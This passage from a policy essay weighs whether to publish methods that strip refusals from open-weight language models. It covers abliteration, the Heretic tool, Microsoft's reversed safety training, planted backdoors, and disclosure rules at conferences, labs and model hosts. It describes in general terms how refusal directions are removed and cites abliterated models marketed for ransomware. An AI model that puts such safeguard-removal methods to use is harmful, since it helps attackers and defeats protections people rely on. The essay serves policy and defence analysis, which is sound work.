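Nanda thinks most of the paper's value is in research too. He says it has more than 400 citations and inspired work inside all the frontier labs, and that for a time people often named it when he asked what had drawn them to studying the inner workings of models. One of his favourite follow-ups is a paper from Meta on guarding against the technique. He is judging his own project, but he also volunteered the error about demand.

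There is less evidence that publishing influences release decisions, which it can do only if developers are willing to act on the warning. Nanda thinks the paper probably made people more aware that open-weight safeguards are fragile, but doesn't know whether this led to any change. More than two years after the post, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, a very capable model that still had this weakness. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that when Anthropic abliterated the model, its scores on three public tests of refusing dangerous requests fell from about 90% to 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability.

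Removing refusals has a second use for defenders, which the 2024 post doesn't mention. An article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) points out that outsiders can observe how much a model would help a terrorist only when its guardrails have failed. A tester who can remove the refusals can measure this before release and then judge whether the model should be released. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-OSS by other means.

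Sellers of models with their safeguards removed make a broader version of the claim. In SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models*, Devon, a co-founder of Abliteration AI, says that defenders need to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, replies that the models are like "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. Both can be right. The need for testing justifies giving the method to testers, but it doesn't obviously justify selling the resulting models to the general public. A developer's own staff can already test a version from before the safety training.

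Opponents of full publication can accept that defenders need a warning and still object to publishing the details. They argue that people who rely on safeguards, such as companies, regulators and the public, need to know that removal is quick and works on the models they use, but don't need to be able to do it themselves. On this view, a general account gives defenders nearly all the benefit of the full code and gives attackers much less.

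A bulletin from the law firm Akerman is a good example of such an account. It describes the Financial Times test of Heretic, then explains which of a company's AI systems are exposed and what policies to adopt. A manager could act on this information without seeing a formula.

The argument is weaker for people who build defences. ReFAT and the decoy method both build the attack's calculation into the defence, so neither team could have worked from a bulletin. The Akerman account also depends on a working tool, because somebody had to run the test before anyone could describe it, though a trusted laboratory could have run it with private software. General accounts can therefore replace full ones for most readers, and most of the few who need more can be identified.

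### When secrecy achieves little

Another argument for openness is that withholding the reversal may not keep it secret. This assumes that the people who would misuse the reversal understand the removal method, and that anyone who understands it can see how to reverse it.

When changing a sign is enough to reverse a method, the reversal is plainly easy to discover. Concept Sliders presents the negative setting as a feature. Leaving it out of the paper would have protected nobody, because users would find it as soon as they dragged the slider the other way.

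It is less clear how much the refusal paper added, because all the parts of its method were already public. Nanda says he didn't think the paper was a big deal, since in 2024 he regarded it as standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. Subtracting one average from another was a common technique, and LEACE had already been used to erase concepts at every layer of a model.

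Even so, nobody had quite combined them. Arditi and colleagues describe two earlier attempts in their post. Rimsky and colleagues found a refusal direction from multiple-choice answers, and steering along it changed the model's choices but didn't bypass refusals in free-form text. Zou and colleagues added a "harmfulness" direction, which raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in one model. According to the post, they reported no results on bypassing refusal. *Jailbreaking Any Open-Source Model in One Line* says that what is apparently the same paper did bypass refusal, so the sources disagree about how close that team came.

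So an expert could have guessed that the method would work, but Bostrom's point about idea hazards still applies: demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. The second assumption is even weaker, because most of the people who now upload abliterated models probably never read work on concept erasure and relied on a tutorial or a ready-made tool.

If another team had published the method six months later, withholding the paper would have prevented at most six months of the additional misuse, and it would have delayed work on defences by six months. Whether the delay would have been worthwhile depends on how much harm the misuse does per month, which in early 2024 was probably not much, given the models of the time. For a method that helps with something catastrophic, a six-month delay could be very valuable.

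Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by his account, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A researcher who quietly drops a project attracts no attention, though. The danger is greater when a paper announces a powerful result and conspicuously omits the method, because readers then know that the method exists and that somebody thought it worth hiding.

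### Openness as a way of catching mistakes

False claims of safety can also cause harm. A company that wrongly believes a concept has been permanently removed may give users freedoms it would otherwise withhold. Outsiders can correct such claims only if they can examine the method.

The clearest case comes from image generators, where Petsiuk and Saenko used combined prompts to refute the ESD paper's claim that users could not bypass its erasure. They say their attacks can help people test and choose between erasers, but admit that someone could also use them maliciously. Publication looks right here because anyone running an erased model on a server can respond by restricting combined prompts, which they would have had no reason to do if they still believed the original claim.

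Other researchers similarly used Heretic to test ReFAT, a defence against abliteration, and found the defence weak. They could do so only because the model, the defence and the attack were all available to them. But Heretic has probably also done more than anything else to spread models stripped of their safeguards.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, applied this reasoning to whole models in an open letter in July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration might ban the domestic use of Chinese open models. Huang argued that open-weight models are easier to safeguard effectively because a broad community of researchers can examine them. Wright notes that Meta, Hugging Face and Microsoft endorsed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not. This split closely matches the companies' commercial interests, which Wright thinks drive the dispute at least as much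 as safety does.

Huang's argument assumes that finding a flaw leads to repairing it. This may be true for the next version of a model, but for the version that people have already downloaded, more scrutiny only increases the number of people who know about the flaw.

### Where the comparison with software fails

The instinct to publish attacks comes largely from computer security. A researcher who finds a hole in a browser usually tells the browser's maker, waits for a patch, and publishes the details once users have had time to install it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accept that disclosure often favours the defenders of software, but argue that AI researchers borrowed this conclusion without checking that its conditions hold. The balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and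 whether people outside the scientific community would make the same discovery independently.

The refusal method does badly on the first condition. Downloaded models cannot be recalled, and people who run abliterated models want the safeguard gone, so they have no reason to install an improved version. Users of a faulty browser, by contrast, want the patch because they are the potential victims. A waiting period before publication therefore offers little, except to a developer whose next model has not come out yet. According to CTC Sentinel, developers can test and improve guardrails between releases.

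Other reversals fit the software pattern much better. If a stranger's upload contains a planted falsehood or a backdoor, the user is the one harmed and will want to replace it. If a hosted steering service lets harmless-sounding concepts weaken refusals, the provider can start checking answers the same day. Providers of closed models can generally respond this way. Wright reports that over eight months Anthropic detected several attempts to use Claude for biological weapons or for rocket guidance software, which was possible only because the requests went through the company's servers.

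The case for disclosure depends on whether the person running the vulnerable copy wants it fixed. Whether the model is open or closed is a good first clue, but the backdoor cases show that it isn't conclusive.

### Cases in which the answer changes

In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered how researchers who study the inner workings of models should decide whether to publish. Their main concern was that a better understanding of neural networks would help people build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. They found no general answer, but suggested sharing riskier work with a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. The refusal paper would probably have passed a review based on their main concern, because deleting a direction doesn't make a model more capable. The problem was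 that it removed safeguards, so a review that looks only for gains in capability would miss most of the reversals that matter here.

The table applies three other questions to six cases. The last column is a judgement, and the severity column is a rough one.

| Case | Is the reversal obvious? | How severe could misuse be? | Can someone fix it afterwards? | What the arguments favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
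| Moving an age slider the other way | Yes | Low | Hardly necessary | Full publication |
| Ablating refusal in the models of 2024 | To specialists | Moderate | Not in downloaded copies | Publishing the finding, with a weaker case for ready-made code |
| A new and easier way to strip a model like GLM-5.3 | Perhaps not | High | Not in downloaded copies | A general account, with details for people who build defences |
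| Rewarding toxicity in drug-design software | Yes, once someone mentions it | Very high | No | A general account without the details |
| A steering service that weakens refusals by accident | No | Moderate | Yes, by the provider | Telling the provider first, then full publication |
| Poison that appears after a deletion request | No | Depends on the system | Yes, by the company that retrains | Full publication, with tests for the attack |

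Publishing the 2024 refusal finding was reasonable because older ways to remove safeguards already existed, specialists half expected the result, and the models had limited capabilities. The stated reason for publishing, that the finding created no new risk, was mistaken. Releasing the code notebook is harder to defend, but removing it would have delayed misuse only briefly.

The argument that an older route already exists is as true of GLM-5.3 as it was of Llama 2, but it is less reassuring because each additional user now gets help from a model that almost matched Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's cyberattack tests. The same increase in uptake therefore causes more expected harm, and a delay of a few months is worth more. A researcher who found a still easier method today could not rely on the ethics paragraph from 2024 alone to justify publishing it.

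When the stakes are very high, a method's details can be risky to publish even if the idea is obvious. Anyone can think of rewarding toxicity instead of penalising it, so hiding the idea behind the MegaSyn experiment would have been pointless once the conference had asked about misuse. But producing a list of molecules also required choices about data, thresholds and software, which the researchers did not publish. As Bostrom's categories suggest, the idea and the details carry separate risks, and in this case the idea provided most of the useful warning. For refusal removal, defenders needed the details, although the idea alone was nearly enough for attackers.

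If a fix is possible, most of the conflict over publishing disappears. The provider or company can use the details to fix the flaw, which ends the attacker's advantage. Withholding them for long therefore mainly protects a faulty system from criticism, even when the attack is hard to guess, as in the two patchable cases in the table. Whether the fix comes before publication matters more than how much detail is published.

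The severity of the potential harm is the hardest thing to judge, because a published method stays public while models improve. Arditi and colleagues assessed the risk of their method largely by comparing it with other ways of unlocking the models then available, although they hoped their work would inform decisions about stronger ones. Within about two and a half years, people were applying the same edit to a model with advanced cyberattack skills. A researcher deciding today whether to publish has to estimate what the method will unlock in the models of 2028 or 2029, and whether another method would unlock them anyway.

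## How laboratories, conferences and model hosts handle disclosure

Researchers who find that a removal method works in reverse mostly decide for themselves what to publish. A conference can make them explain the decision or, occasionally, reject the paper, and hosting websites can refuse to carry the code or the altered models. The rules fit open-weight models badly because most of them come from computer security or general research ethics, where somebody can usually fix a flaw or stop an experiment.

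### What conferences ask for and what they can block

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers without one before review. On the checklist, authors releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse must describe their safeguards or explain why they have none. Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review. Under the 2025 call for papers, ethics reviewers could only comment, but the program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality.

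ICML and ICLR, the other two large general conferences in the field, rely more on statements. Since 2024, ICML has required a statement on each paper's broader impact. Its instructions include a stock sentence for authors who see no consequences worth highlighting, so authors can meet the requirement without considering misuse. ICLR requires authors to accept a code of ethics, but a separate ethics statement is optional.

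The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, requires authors to state in a checklist whether they discuss the risks of their work. For its 2021 conference, it also reserved the right to reject papers whose authors had broken its code of ethics or had not adequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns.

USENIX Security, a computer security conference, has the strongest requirements for notifying affected parties. Since its 2025 edition, every paper has had to discuss ethics, and authors who report a vulnerability have to explain how they disclosed it. The committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds. But the conference also expects authors to share their code and data unless they can justify keeping them private, so researchers with a new way to remove a model's refusals would have to justify withholding the code. At NeurIPS,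 authors are instead asked on a checklist to justify a risky release that has no safeguards.

Conferences also act late. NeurIPS accepted the paper by Arditi and colleagues, but they had posted it six months before the conference met in December 2024. Russinovich and colleagues posted their reversal of safety training as a preprint in February 2026. Rejecting a paper that is already online doesn't stop people from downloading it. Conference rules may still influence researchers earlier, because people who hope to be accepted write with the requirements in mind. The rules don't influence someone like Weidmann, who released Heretic as software and didn't need a conference's approval.

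### Disclosure policies written for software

Company policies on software flaws mostly follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing later. Under its June 2025 outbound policy, OpenAI at first reports privately any flaws that its staff and AI systems find in other organisations' software, and it sets no fixed deadline for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for serious software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing, plus up to 30 more for users to install a fix that arrives in time. Microsoft asks outside researchers to report flaws privately and wait for an update before publishing. Anthropic accepts reports of security flaws and, separately, of ways around its models' safeguards.

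These policies work less well for abliteration, as the Financial Times test of Heretic in May 2026 shows. According to the Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reprints the Financial Times report, the security company Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its findings. Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its open models before launch. Google therefore already knew about the weakness and had no patch to prepare, so the lack of notice looks less careless than it would for an ordinary software flaw.

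Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it assesses its open models before release and holds back any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. Both companies therefore rely on judging the risk correctly before they publish the weights. Weidmann said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, which leaves no realistic time to report the problem and wait.

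Advance notice could have given GitHub, which hosts Heretic, time to consider whether to remove the tool before the newspaper drew attention to it. GitHub's reply to the newspaper suggests that it would have left the tool up anyway.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI held back

Microsoft published the GRP-Obliteration paper without the code. Russinovich and colleagues write in their impact statement that they are withholding it to reduce misuse and may share it on request for legitimate research, but they don't explain there how they decide what counts as legitimate. The paper does give the training objective, the request used in the single-request version and the full instructions for the scoring model, so a competent team could rebuild the method.

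Withholding the code still gives some protection, because someone who can run a finished program but can't build a reinforcement learning system gets little from the formulas. That protection lasts only until someone else shares a working version.

The paper covers models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Neither the impact statement nor Microsoft's announcement mentions warning any of these developers, though the researchers may have done so privately. The researchers say they published because making the weakness explicit should help others develop safer and more robust models.

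OpenAI trained hostile versions of GPT-OSS before releasing the model, while it could still cancel the release, and outside experts reviewed the method. It then published the ordinary model's weights and a paper about the tests, but not the weights of the hostile versions. Outside researchers who first receive a model's weights on launch day can't report a problem in time for the developer to cancel the release.

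The weakness of such a test is that the company judges its own product and has a commercial interest in releasing it. Casper and colleagues propose staged deployment, in which a developer gives people partial access before releasing the weights. The developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans. Outside researchers could also report problems early enough to affect the release.

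### Who released what

The table compares six published cases. "Unknown" means that the published accounts don't settle the point, and private warnings may have taken place.

| Case | Released | Withheld | Told beforehand | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, 2022 (toxic molecules) | Article | Details of the method | The Swiss conference's organisers, and the journal's editor and reviewers | To warn the field about misuse |
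| Mithril Security, 2023 (planted false fact) | Article and edited weights | Unknown | Unknown | Education |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 (refusal direction) | Blog post, paper and working code | Unknown | Unknown | Little or no added risk, and better decisions about releasing models |
| OpenAI, 2025 (hostile training of GPT-OSS) | Paper and ordinary weights | Weights of the hostile versions | Outside experts | To estimate the worst case before release |
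| Russinovich and colleagues, 2026 (reversed safety training) | Paper and summary | Code, except on request | Unknown | To support safer models |
| Financial Times and Alice, 2026 (test of Heretic) | News report | Unknown | Alice did not tell Meta, Google or GitHub | To help society prepare |

Only Mithril Security publicly released an altered model. This is usually the hardest kind of release to undo, because other people can copy the weights before anyone takes them down. Mithril planted an obviously false claim about the Moon landing, so the copies could do little damage. Releasing a capable model without refusals would be much harder to defend, even if its makers also meant it as a demonstration.

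Collaborations Pharmaceuticals received the most outside scrutiny before publication and removed the most detail, partly at the journal's request. Arditi and colleagues first published a blog post, which didn't need an editor's approval.

### Reporting a flaw that many models share

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It has three parts:

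1. Researchers would file standard reports and follow agreed rules while testing.
2. Companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, including safety problems that ordinary security programmes exclude. They would also promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.
3. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

Reporting a flaw to a single company can work when the model runs on that company's servers. In 2023, for example, researchers found a prompt that made ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training data. They told OpenAI, which could change the service for every user at once, and waited 90 days before publishing.

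A method like abliteration affects many developers' models. If a researcher told only Google, Google might protect its next Gemma model, but Meta and Alibaba would not hear about the problem. The researcher would also have to consider people who build on these models. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm. For example, DeepSeek made the models in Microsoft's tests by training Llama and Qwen models further, so a flaw in one of them may originate with Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

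A complete list of recipients would include developers, companies that adapt models, hosts and perhaps thousands of individual uploaders, some of whom publish abliterated models themselves. Sending a warning to all of them would be close to publishing it. A central body could limit early warnings to developers and large providers, but it would then have to decide who qualifies.

Even a warning that reached everybody would help some recipients much more than others. A company that hosts an open model can filter its inputs and outputs, and customers can't switch the filters off. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters, as Casper and colleagues note. A developer can add a defence to a model before releasing it, but not to copies already downloaded.

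The proposed system suits planted behaviour better than removed refusals, because people running a backdoored model will want to replace it once the host warns them. For removed refusals, it would mainly help developers learn about new methods sooner.

### What Hugging Face prohibits and what it removes

Hugging Face can stop offering an altered model to its site's visitors, which a developer can't do. Its policy bans content designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to systems, and attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Clear violations are subject to immediate action, according to a copy of the rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

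The first of these bans depends on what the content was designed to do. Abliteration stops a model from refusing many kinds of requests, including requests for malware, but does not tailor it to any one of them. Stokel-Walker therefore sees the difficulty as distinguishing an unrestricted tool from one expressly intended for attacks.

Another part of the policy could apply much more broadly. According to ConductAtlas, it requires users to reduce risks before they upload anything that *could* be used to generate material that sexually exploits children or supports terrorism. This duty depends on what a model can produce, whatever its maker intended. The modified Gemma 3 in the Financial Times test, for example, wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Read literally, the duty would seem to cover many abliterated models, whose makers have deliberately removed one of the main protections.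 But a duty to reduce risks is looser than a ban, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of abliterated models, which suggests that it doesn't read the duty this way.

Hugging Face could be stricter about abliterated models without waiting for a new law. Its policy lets it remove or disable content at its discretion, suspend or close accounts, and extend moderation to new types of content as machine learning advances. Uploaders can dispute moderation decisions, and intellectual property complaints go through a separate channel. If the company did act against abliterated models, it would have to explain to many users why their uploads had become unacceptable.

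In early October 2026 the host removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title described it as abliterated for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. The uploader said that in its own tests this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts advertised models for offensive security. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative said it was built for that purpose and claimed to have tested it on producing working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a person types.

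Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. It may have acted on a complaint about that model or objected to its title. If the title was the reason, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a vaguer one without changing the model. But the title does not fully explain the decision, because Hugging Face left up another model, which its makers advertised for offensive security and which seems to fit the policy's ban at least as well as the removed one.

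According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review commissioned by the British government, notes that hosts can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. The report also warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public. A security team and a criminal might download the same file, which is a reason for caution about sweeping removals. That reason is stronger for a general abliterated model than for one whose makers advertise it for ransomware.

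Political pressure on hosts may grow. In late April, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models by the research consortium NCITE. One member, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people can get the models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. This makes the models easier to find, but also means lawmakers know which companies to approach. Stokel-Walker thinks Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the site's handling of uncensored models an even bigger issue.

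### GitHub's more permissive rule

GitHub deliberately allows tools that people can use for both attack and defence. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy lets people post research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits because this research has educational value and benefits the security community. GitHub assumes that people who post such projects have good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access to a particular copy to disrupt an ongoing unlawful attack or malware campaign.

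GitHub would find it hard to justify removing Heretic under this rule, because Heretic edits AI models and does not attack computers. The policy covers technical harms, such as downtime, data loss and physical damage, and GitHub would have to connect the tool to a current campaign causing them. A model stripped of its safeguards may have helped an attacker write malware, but Heretic is several steps away from the resulting damage. If such a model gives advice on committing fraud, it may cause no technical harm.

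GitHub's rules target active attacks, while Hugging Face's mainly target content that is harmful by design. A general tool for removing refusals, and the general models it produces, can therefore comply with both sets of rules even if some users cause serious harm with them.

### Meta's legal notice to Heretic

A developer can also use the law against altered copies of its models. In 2026 the Heretic project announced that it had received a legal notice from a company representing Meta. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises the statement, in which the project said it had removed every model derived from Llama from the repositories it controlled. The project also mocked the request by saying it was "recanting" the models, and brought up the lawsuits over how Meta had created Llama.

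The project is the only known source for this account. Meta has not publicly confirmed the notice, and neither the Financial Times article of 25 May nor NPR's report of 31 May mentions it. The legal ground is also unknown, as the published summary doesn't specify which terms Meta thought the project had broken. Llama's licence is a plausible ground, since it requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use rules.

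If the account is accurate, the notice had a narrow effect. It covered the project's own Llama derivatives, but other people had made most of the thousands of models created with Heretic. The project did not withdraw the tool, which anyone could still use on a downloaded Llama model. Developers who release models under more permissive licences would also find it harder to send such a notice. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-OSS under the Apache licence, which lets people modify and redistribute the model for almost any purpose.

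The Heretic Project responded to outside pressure by making itself harder to remove. In an online discussion, it called itself "under attack" and rated how well it could survive losing each service it used. Its source code was on GitHub, with a read-only copy on a German site. Nearly all the models were on Hugging Face, and Weidmann was the only person who could change the main code. The project has since released the tool through a peer-to-peer network, which stores the files on many users' computers, and opened a discussion group on a service that no single company controls.

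The tool is much easier to preserve in this way than the models. Each release of the tool takes up 200 to 300 kilobytes, while a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes, roughly half a million times as much. Volunteers can keep copies of the tool at almost no cost, but somebody has to pay to store and deliver thousands of large models. Hugging Face's decisions therefore matter more for finished models than GitHub's do for the tool.

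Removing the finished models would not stop anyone willing to run Heretic on an original model. It would mainly affect people who want a model that already works. They would need a suitable computer and some patience to make their own, or they could pay a service such as Abliteration AI, which can deliver its models to customers without Hugging Face.
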